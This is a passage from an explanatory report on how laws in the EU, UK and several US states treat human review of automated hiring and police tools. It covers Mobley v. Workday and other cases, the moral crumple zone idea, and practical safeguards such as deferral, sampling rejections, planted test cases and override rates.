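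California has two sets of rules with different tests. Early drafts of the state privacy regulator's rules covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions, but the final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is outside these rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. From 1 January 2027, covered businesses that use this technology for hiring and other significant decisions must give people notice, explain the decision on request and, in some cases, let them opt out.

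California's civil rights regulator uses a wider definition than the state's privacy rules do. Its employment discrimination rules, which took effect in October 2025, cover any automated system that makes a decision or facilitates a human one. If a recruiter carefully reviews each score, a tool can therefore fall outside the privacy rules and still be covered by the civil rights rules.

Illinois has one of the lowest thresholds. Since January 2026, House Bill 3773 has required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and various other employment decisions. The law sets no minimum for how much the AI must influence the decision. It also forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, or to use zip codes as a stand-in for those groups.

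Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 became law in May 2026. It requires employers to tell applicants about technology whose output makes an employment decision or is a "substantial factor" in it, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. This covers many common workplace tools, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* (2026). Employers also can't use the AI's involvement as a defense against a discrimination claim. The employment duties apply to systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026) and don't include risk assessments or internal governance.

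Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which has one of the most detailed definitions, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as employment, education, housing and health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending or narrowing the options. The law can therefore cover a tool even when a manager makes every decision personally.

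Colorado employers will have to notify applicants before using such a tool. If they reject someone, they have 30 days to describe the tool's role and explain how to ask for more information. The applicant can also ask the employer to correct inaccurate data and provide a meaningful human review. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, such as the original application, and must not default to the software's output. The employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

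### Federal policy on police AI

None of these state and city laws sets general rules for police software. Colorado's list of covered areas includes essential government services but doesn't mention stops or arrests. Federal law enforcement agencies instead have to follow a policy that the White House budget office issued in April 2025.

The policy uses the "principal basis" test, under which DHS classed Mobile Fortify, but not ELITE, as high-impact. An agency can't avoid the test merely by having a person oversee the decision. For a high-impact system, the agency must test it before use, assess its likely impact, monitor the results, train staff, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, but their chief AI officers can waive requirements. The policy doesn't bind state or local police, so it wouldn't cover a local officer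 who buys similar software or stops a driver after a federal tip.

The term "principal basis" is also open to interpretation. If an agency combines a score with a database search and an analyst's opinion, it can argue that none of the three was a principal basis for the decision. The broader Colorado test would probably cover the score, since it would be more than a trivial factor, but that law doesn't apply to federal agents.

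### The incentive to add a nominal human

A rule that applies only when no human is meaningfully involved gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. With 10,000 applicants, a recruiter who spends five minutes on each application needs about 833 hours, while one who clicks "confirm" after ten seconds needs about 28. If the employer records only the clicks, its files will look the same in both cases.

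EU and UK law don't accept the ten-second review as meaningful, so it helps the employer only as long as no regulator or court finds out. The Uber case shows that judges can put the burden on the company, but the drivers first had to suspect that software was responsible and bring a case.

Employers have more reason to pretend that a human decides when the law makes it hard to automate openly. An EU employer that admits to automating rejections needs one of the few exceptions in Article 22. A UK employer can admit to it and carry on if it provides the safeguards, so it has less reason to pretend. The UK's permissive approach could therefore produce more honest records, though people who want more human decisions may dislike it. Some employers with nominal reviewers are not pretending. Most of the employers the ICO contacted sincerely thought that their managers were deciding.

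A recruiter might review every application carefully and still miss half of the software's mistakes. The careful review would normally be enough to take the process outside Article 22, so applicants who were wrongly rejected would lose the right to contest the decision under that article. Laws that cover any significant influence on a decision avoid this problem, as the table shows.

| Law | When it covers a hiring tool | Can careful human review take the tool outside it? | Applies from |
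|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is based solely on automated processing | Yes | May 2018 |
| UK data protection law | The decision involves no meaningful human involvement | Yes | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | The developer intends the tool for recruitment | No | 2 December 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The output stands alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | Yes, if other criteria carry enough weight | July 2023 (enforcement) |
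| California privacy rules | The tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| California civil rights rules | The tool makes or facilitates a decision | No | October 2025 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | The employer uses AI in an employment decision | No | January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The output materially influences the decision | No | 1 January 2027 |
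| Connecticut SB 5 | The output is a substantial factor in the decision | Not while it remains a substantial factor | October 2027 (new systems) |

Covering more tools has drawbacks. If nearly every employer uses some AI, a notice like the one Illinois requires will do little to help applicants work out whether software rejected them. Employers also have to work out which of their ordinary programs the law covers. Colorado addresses this by excluding a long list of tools, including calculators, spell-checkers, databases and some spreadsheets.

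Colorado's law excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing. This exclusion could matter a great deal in hiring. In the study by Surati and colleagues, a recruiter passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers, who very rarely checked the transcripts. If a summary contains no score or recommendation, an employer could argue that the law doesn't apply, even if the summary left out the candidate's best answer.

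Broad laws also tend to meet more opposition, and some legislatures have responded by requiring less of employers. Colorado's original AI Act, from 2024, would have imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A large AI developer challenged the act in federal court in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice intervened in support of the challenge (Holland & Knight, 2026). The following month, Colorado replaced the act with the current law, which drops that duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Connecticut's employment rules mainly require disclosure. The EU kept its duties for a broad range of tools but postponed them by 16 months.

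Colorado's right to a review after rejection would take less staff time than having a person read every application. If 300 of the 10,000 applicants asked for a review and each review took five minutes, the employer would need 25 hours rather than 833. That is slightly less than the 28 hours needed for ten-second clicks, and the reviewer would have to look at the evidence. But suitable applicants who didn't ask for a review would remain rejected.

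## Who answers for a wrong automated rejection or police stop?

An employer is legally responsible for the applicants it rejects, and a police force for the people it stops. Holding either to account requires showing what went wrong, and several organisations may each have done part of the work. The software company says that its customer makes the decisions. The customer says that a manager or officer had the final say, but that person followed the software's score.

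A rejected applicant could complain to the software supplier, the employer and the manager without reaching anyone who had judged the application, even if all three described their roles truthfully. Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, told HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. Most of the employers the ICO contacted believed that their managers were deciding. A manager who rejected every candidate rated red could reply that the software had assigned the rating.

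A police stop can involve even more companies and agencies. In the Border Patrol's programme, one company may supply the cameras and another the software. A federal agent passes on a tip, and a local deputy pulls the driver over. The deputy may not know why the car attracted attention, and the agent may never see the driver.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes how the last person in such a chain often takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had suggested that a valve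 was closed when it was stuck open.

A recruiter with 10,000 applications and a week to sort them is in a similar position. The employer chose the tool and the deadline, but if a rejection turns out to be discriminatory, the employer can point to a policy that told the recruiter to review every score. The recruiter is more likely to face discipline at work than a lawsuit, because the federal appeals court that covers California has held that individual supervisors aren't liable under the main US laws against race, sex and age discrimination in employment.

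The idea fits some police cases less well. In 2023, after Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, the police chief blamed poor investigative work. That explanation was convenient for the department, which had bought the face recognition software. But a detective with days to check a match has much more control than a recruiter with seconds for each CV, and blaming only the software would excuse a detective who could have found the mistake.

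### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case on AI hiring is about whether the software company can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform, and every employer had turned him down. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he says he was already doing equivalent work as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

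Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the claim in January 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she found that it didn't support any of Mobley's theories about why a software supplier should be liable, but she let him revise it.

The second version did better. US discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin held that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether a person or a program does the work. By contrast, she said, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be liable, because the spreadsheet takes no part in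 deciding whom to hire.

Lin also put a hypothetical to Workday's lawyer, in which a supplier knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the supplier weren't liable either, nobody would be.

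Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday had intended to discriminate. In his remaining federal claims, he alleges *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whatever its purpose. He has to prove a significant disparity and show that the tools caused it. Lin hadn't yet weighed any evidence, because at that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true.

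In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard Mobley had to meet a "low bar". The only immediate effect was that other applicants would receive notice of the case.

Workday had argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone, so the collective had no members. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) answers this partly by citing Workday's own description of its Candidate Skills Match feature. It compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin wrote that someone with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation,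 even if the software can't reject anyone without the employer's participation. The applicants therefore don't have to prove that the process was fully automated.

The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. The collective excludes people whom the software screened using only the employer's own criteria. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, though many of these would fall outside the definition.

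The next disputes were about which laws apply and who holds the evidence. In March 2026, Lin held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. She later refused to let Workday appeal that question early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

A ruling on evidence in May 2026 shows how scattered responsibility can make a claim harder to prove. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the applicants wanted Workday's tests for bias and its customers' data on applicants. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. Workday's lawyers had selected the test data to give legal advice, so the tests were confidential. Workday did not control the applicant data, because it had no right to demand it from customers. Yet some of the organisations the applicants had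 asked for data told them to get it from Workday.

Beeler did order Workday to hand over demographic reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire. In June the company told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, but the people suing it can't check the results of those tests.

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she reasoned that the law makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct, so Workday's liability doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable too. She also let one applicant argue that the tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. But she threw out a race claim and a theory based on Workday's hiring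 of its own staff, because the applicants had added them without permission.

### Did the tool decide anything?

In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to let them represent much larger groups in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

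Workday argues that its customers choose which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It adds that the applicants' expert declined to say what caused the rejections, and didn't analyse age because the data the applicants obtained doesn't include it.

The applicants argue that the tools take part in the decision by showing employers whom to favour. They point to rejections within hours and to Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". They also allege, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, that the AI learns from employers' existing workforces and may reproduce their biases, which Workday disputes.

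A rejection at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence that no person read the application, but not that Workday's AI rejected it, since the employer may have set a knock-out question that did. Under Lin's spreadsheet comparison, the employer would be responsible for that rejection. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, concludes that employers need to be able to show which AI features they turned on, what criteria they set and why.

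Mobley's 100 rejections don't show whether there was discrimination either. The applicants cite testimony that Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time by luck alone. If the chance were 3%, about one in 21 would be. To show discrimination, the applicants need to compare large groups of job seekers.

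Workday says that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence about the feature's effect, because most applications fail anyway. Suppose employers without the feature advance 5% of applicants of every age, and those with it advance 5% of younger applicants but only 3% of older ones. Older applicants would fail 95% of the time without the feature and 97% of the time with it. They would hardly notice the difference, even though the feature would have cut their chances of advancing by two-fifths.

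No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. On 9 March 2027, Lin will hear both motions, which concern whether the applicants can sue together. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to bring their own cases, and few people can afford to sue a software company over one job application.

### Seeing the score, and losing an excuse

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, depends little on who made the decision. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs credit reports and background checks. An employer that buys such a report must get the applicant's permission and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. If the applicant disputes something in the report, the company that compiled it must investigate.

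Kistler and Bhaumik say that Eightfold's profiles and scores are consumer reports, so applicants should be able to see and correct them. Eightfold says it relies on data that candidates share or its customers provide. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, presents the case as a test of whether AI scoring triggers consumer-reporting duties. If it does, applicants could see their scores without first proving that they were discriminated against or that the score caused their rejection.

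A right to correct a score would work best for factual mistakes. If the software missed an applicant's degree, they could send proof and ask for a new score. It is much less clear how someone could correct a prediction that they would do the job badly.

Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 has barred employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim on the ground that they used an automated tool. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's tests for bias but doesn't have to. This gives employers a reason to test, and to show the commission the results if they are good. If other courts follow Beeler's ruling, an employer whose lawyers run the tests may be able to keep bad results confidential.

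The rule probably changes less than it seems to. Lin's 2024 order cites a 1978 Supreme Court decision to support the point that employers can't avoid responsibility by delegating a discriminatory programme to someone else. Connecticut has stated a similar principle plainly, but a rejected applicant still has to prove the discrimination.

Applicants can now expect less federal help than when Mobley sued. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator, supported him earlier in the case. Under an April 2025 executive order, federal agencies must give disparate impact cases a lower priority, so enforcement now depends more on private lawsuits, states and cities.

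### New York's audit of its own enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's hiring law, so an applicant doesn't need a lawyer to complain. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and reported in December 2025 that it had been ineffective.

The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in those two years. The city's 311 helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

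Better call handling would fix only part of this, because applicants have to suspect that software played a role before they can complain, and an employer that ignores the law won't have sent the notice that would tell them. According to Mills, the department has agreed to carry out most of the auditors' recommendations. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

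### Bridges v South Wales Police

A British court was firmer with a police force that relied on its supplier and its officers. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition in Cardiff, where police cameras had probably scanned him while he was shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020.

It found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's assessment of the risks to people's data was also inadequate. The force had breached its duty to consider equality as well, because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

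The supplier had refused to reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court called this understandable but held that the force couldn't delegate its duty. The force also pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying faces.

Bridges won declarations that the force had acted unlawfully. He didn't prove that the software was biased, and the court rejected his argument that the scanning disproportionately intruded on his privacy. The ruling therefore establishes what a police force must find out before using the cameras, but not who would compensate someone officers stopped because of a false match.

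### The Detroit settlement

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false facial recognition match, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules.

Officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they can hold the line-up. In Williams's case, the line-up added almost nothing, because the security contractor who picked him out had watched the same footage the software had searched. The department must also train officers in the technology's risks and review every case since 2017 in which it used a face match to obtain an arrest warrant.

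A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. The settlement treats the wrongful arrest as a failure of the whole department, so it does more than punish the detective. But it binds only Detroit, and the city agreed to it after Williams had learned how the police found him, which many defendants never learn.

### When the court doesn't hear about the flag

In 2024 the *Washington Post* examined police records of more than 1,000 investigations that had used facial recognition. Officers often hid its use in their reports, for example by writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". The "wall" stops described earlier can hide the software in the same way.

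A defendant who suspects this would need to learn several things.

| What the defendant needs to learn | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Whether software or another agency prompted the stop, and when | That the reported reason is incomplete |
| Messages between the agency and the officer | Whether the officer planned a search before meeting the driver |
| The facts behind the flag | Whether the agency had grounds for suspicion that the officer could rely on |
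| How often similar flags have been right | How much weight the flag deserves |
| After a face match, the original image, any edits and the other candidates | Whether someone else fits as well or better |

Courts disagree about how much prosecutors must disclose about a face search. In 2018 a Florida appeal court upheld the conviction of Willie Lynch, who had not received the other photographs that a search returned. It held that he hadn't shown the photographs would have helped him, which was difficult to do without seeing them. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give the defence the other possible matches and information about the software, including its error rates.

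Traffic stops are harder to contest. The officer's motive doesn't affect whether the stop was lawful, so prosecutors can argue that the flag is irrelevant. The defence has a better argument if the officer prolonged the stop and relies on the tip to justify the delay, because the court then has to ask what the tip was based on.

A driver who is never charged has no criminal hearing at which to ask about the stop. Alek Schott's lawyers could question the deputy, Joel Babb, about the WhatsApp group because Schott sued. But US law makes it much easier to sue local officers than federal officers for violating the Constitution. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper seek damages from a Border Patrol agent on constitutional grounds. A driver can sometimes sue the federal government under a separate law, which has its own limits. A deputy who stops a driver because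 of a federal agent's tip may therefore have to defend the stop personally, while the agent does not.

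## Which safeguards make human review count?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective review. A reviewer needs *causal power*, the ability to change the outcome, and *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation and the options. They also need *self-control*, which includes the ability to stay focused on the task, and *fitting intentions*, a wish to reduce the risks that the review is meant to reduce.

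A review can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. The Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides lacked causal power. The deputy who stopped Alek Schott could have let him drive on, but he lacked epistemic access because he didn't know what had made the car suspicious. A recruiter reading the 200th CV of the day may have little self-control left. To illustrate the role of intentions, the EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian system that, between 2016 and 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff could override the system, but managers' targets rewarded them for issuing more notices, and many processed notices without a proper review.

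According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also what makes someone morally responsible. An employer that gives a recruiter only seconds to review each CV therefore can't fairly blame the recruiter for what they miss. The conditions can conflict. Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions may make them more attentive, but requiring a report after every override may lead them to let wrong results stand. Sterz and colleagues based the four conditions on argument rather than experiment, and they don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough.

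### Dividing the work of oversight

Some mistakes show up only across many applicants, so a hiring manager who meets all four conditions can still miss them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone checks individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, someone watches how the tool performs over many cases. In the compliance layer, someone checks that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties. People in every layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act and, if necessary, intervene.

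In the framework's hiring example, applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 past applicants rates each person's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially if English isn't the applicant's first language, so a good candidate can get a low score.

A tool warns the hiring manager about poor audio or an error-filled transcript. The manager can then ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. A technician watches for shifts in different groups' scores and can stop the scoring model. Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness. They can also stop the model and suggest a fix.

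Suppose the software marks non-native speakers down by ten points. A manager with 20 applicants, three of them non-native speakers, would probably just see three weak candidates. A technician comparing 2,000 applicants would see a gap between the groups, although someone would still have to find out whether the software had caused it.

Writing down everyone's role in the example showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The manager also has to fill the job quickly while checking the software, a kind of role conflict that Sterz and colleagues warn about. Gaube and colleagues wrote the example to show how an employer could plan its oversight, but they haven't tested whether following the plan would catch more mistakes.

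### Passing uncertain cases to a person

The warning tool flags applicants whom the software is likely to misjudge. *Deferral* applies this idea to every case, so the system decides the clear ones and passes the uncertain ones to a person.

Let *p* be the estimated chance that an applicant is suitable. Suppose that rejecting a suitable applicant costs 100, advancing an unsuitable one costs 20, and having a person review an application costs 5. If reviewers never make mistakes, the expected costs are:

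- automatic rejection: 100*p*
- automatic advancement: 20(1 − *p*)
- human review: 5

Automatic rejection is cheaper than review only if *p* is below 0.05, and automatic advancement only if *p* is above 0.75. A person should review everyone in between.

| Chance of being suitable | Cost of rejecting | Cost of advancing | Cost of reviewing | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 19.6 | 5 | Reject |
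| 10% | 10 | 18 | 5 | Review |
| 40% | 40 | 12 | 5 | Review |
| 80% | 80 | 4 | 5 | Advance |

Much depends on who decides how serious each mistake is. The applicant bears most of the loss from a false rejection. An employer with plenty of good candidates might rate its own loss from one at 10 rather than 100, and by the same calculation it would then reject everyone with less than a 50% chance of being suitable.

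In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used this kind of rule to decide when an expert should check software that predicts whether a river is too warm for salmon. They weighted a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. The software could therefore call a day safe without review only if its chance of being wrong was below 1%, but it could raise an alarm without review if that chance was as high as 33%.

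The calculation works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 4% of the applicants given a 4% chance are suitable. If the true figure is 12%, each automatic rejection costs the employer 12 on average, when a review would have cost 5. The selective labels problem makes this error hard to detect from the employer's own records.

Scores can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for one group. Suppose the video interview software gives 1,000 applicants each a 4% chance of being suitable. Of the 900 native speakers, 18 are suitable (2%), and of the 100 non-native speakers, 22 are suitable (22%). The overall rate is 4%, matching the score, so the employer rejects everyone. Missing the 22 suitable non-native speakers costs 2,200, whereas reviewing all 100 non-native speakers would have cost 500.

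A tool may also be less certain about groups that were rare in its training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that deferring uncertain cases can then widen existing gaps between groups. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), this can happen even as average accuracy improves, so an employer that looked only at the average would think the design was working.

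If reviewers follow the score, deferring cases to them only adds cost. For an applicant with a 10% chance, automatic rejection has an expected cost of 10. If a reviewer sees the low score and rejects the applicant, the expected cost rises to 15.

Reviewers who think for themselves also make mistakes. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were right about 75% of the time when they used the weaker AI. If reviewers are that accurate with both suitable and unsuitable applicants, the expected cost of a review rises from 5 to 10 + 20*p*. Review is then worthwhile only for applicants whose chance of being suitable is between 12.5% and 25%. If reviewers were right less than 65% of the time, review would never be worthwhile.

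An employer therefore needs to know how accurate its reviewers are on the cases the software finds hard. Yu and colleagues show that review improves accuracy only if the reviewers do better than the software on the cases it passes to them. To meet that bar in their river test, the experts had to be right about 93% of the time. When the researchers applied the software to ten river stations it hadn't been trained on, a check for unfamiliar data sent every case to an expert. Sending every case was the cheapest policy at eight of the stations, but only if the experts were perfect and had unlimited time. An employer that uses an old tool for a new kind of job could also end up with far more cases to review.

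### Letting software advance people but not reject them

An employer can set the lower threshold to zero, so that the software advances strong applicants and a person reads all the other applications. An interviewer may notice the mistake when the software wrongly advances someone, but would never meet an applicant it wrongly rejected. That argument is the main support for this design, which no experiment described above has tested.

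The design fails if candidates advanced automatically take all 50 interview slots, because a recruiter who finds a good candidate among the other 950 applications then has no interview to offer. Sterz and colleagues call this sort of choice a "pseudo-option". The ICO similarly wants a person to assess candidates while the assessment can still affect who is selected. The employer could hold back 15 of the 50 interviews for candidates a recruiter picks from the rest. But if the recruiter has no time to read those applications and rejects them in bulk, the software still decides who gets an interview.

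### Judging before seeing the score

Recruiters can write down their own view of an applicant before the software shows them a score. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty, based on witness statements. A simulated AI agreed with the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. Of the people who judged the third case before seeing the AI's wrong assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

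The people who judged first then saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or change it. After that, only 43% gave the right answer, compared with 34% of those who saw the AI's assessment first, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those who saw the AI's assessment first did better when it was right, with 63% judging both of those cases correctly, against 35% of those who judged first.

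Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a more lasting benefit. In the experiment, 240 trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. Two-thirds of them received AI advice, half of which was misleading. When the advice was misleading, deciding before seeing it nearly doubled the odds of a correct final answer and cut the odds of copying the advice completely by 60%. When the advice was good, trainees who decided first did slightly worse, but this could have been chance. Having to commit to a reason may have helped Yan's trainees stand by their first answer, though the experiment didn't test that.

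Neither experiment involved recruiters. Even if recording a first judgment has little effect on final decisions, it gives the employer useful evidence. The EDPS points out that this record makes automation bias easier to detect, because an auditor can count how often people abandon their own judgment for the system's recommendation.

Recruiters could get around this safeguard by writing "maybe" for everyone and waiting for the score. A list sorted by score would also reveal the ranking before anyone opened a CV, so the employer would have to shuffle it. Someone also has to read every application, so this design is more practical for the few that the software passes on than for all 10,000.

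### Reading a sample of the rejections

An employer that can't read every rejected application can read a random sample. In the earlier example, 70 of the 950 applicants left off the shortlist were suitable. A recruiter could read 100 of the 950 applications in about eight hours and would usually find between three and 12 suitable people. The employer could use that count to estimate how many suitable people the tool had missed, from a few dozen to more than 100, and could investigate why.

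The employer would learn more by interviewing or hiring some of the people in the sample, because it would see how people with low scores perform.

The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds mistakes after the decisions have taken effect, and does nothing for people outside the sample. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and recommends including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. An employer can easily make sampling worthless by drawing the sample only from successful applicants, or by showing the reviewer the scores.

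### Planting mistakes

Many airports test whether screeners notice rare threats by using software to project pictures of guns, knives or bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage, as described in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Screeners find out immediately whether they spotted a planted threat. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

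Frequent tests may help because people get worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. A recruiter who rarely finds a good CV among the low-scoring ones may likewise stop looking carefully.

An employer could add a strong fictitious application with a low score to those a manager reviews. If the manager rejects it, they either didn't read it or followed the score. This test would have exposed the manager in the ICO's red, amber and green case.

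In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Suppose software misjudged 100 of 1,000 job applications, and recruiters checked them all with the same accuracy and acted on every objection. They would correct 44 mistakes and add 90. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even when they seemed to recognise that the AI was wrong. A test should therefore record whether reviewers notice a mistake and what they do about it.

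Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, especially if the employer reuses the same few CVs. An employer that wants good results can also plant obvious mistakes. The applications have to be fictitious, because a real applicant given a false score could miss out on a job.

### Limiting caseloads and counting overrides

The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during review. At five minutes per application, a recruiter can read 84 in seven hours, so the 950 applications left off the shortlist would take more than 11 days. The evidence that a limit makes people better reviewers is weak, since experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. But a limit stops an employer from assigning all 950 to one person for one afternoon. The employer could still get around it by raising the threshold for automatic rejection, so that fewer cases reach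 a person.

The checklist also suggests measuring how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect. Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalonia, estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. Those prisoners may still have been riskier than average, so the officials weren't necessarily wrong to agree. But the two figures together give a better reason to investigate than the 3.2% alone.

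If managers set a target for overrides, staff can meet it by changing decisions at random. If staff have to write a reason only when they override a recommendation, they have an incentive to agree with it. An employer could reduce that incentive by asking for a short reason either way.

The EDPS describes its checklist as a tool for self-assessment rather than a formal test of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains that checklists are simple but may not work, while testing real reviewers in many different settings takes a lot of resources. An employer could tick the box for a workload limit without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors. The EDPS also warns against using review to compensate for a bad system, and says that a system shouldn't go into use if it frequently needs human intervention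 to avoid harm.

### Notice, explanation and appeal

An applicant may know that their microphone failed or that their foreign degree meets the requirement, even if the recruiter doesn't and the software didn't account for it. To use that knowledge, the applicant has to learn that software was involved, get an explanation specific enough to reveal the mistake and find someone who can reverse the decision.

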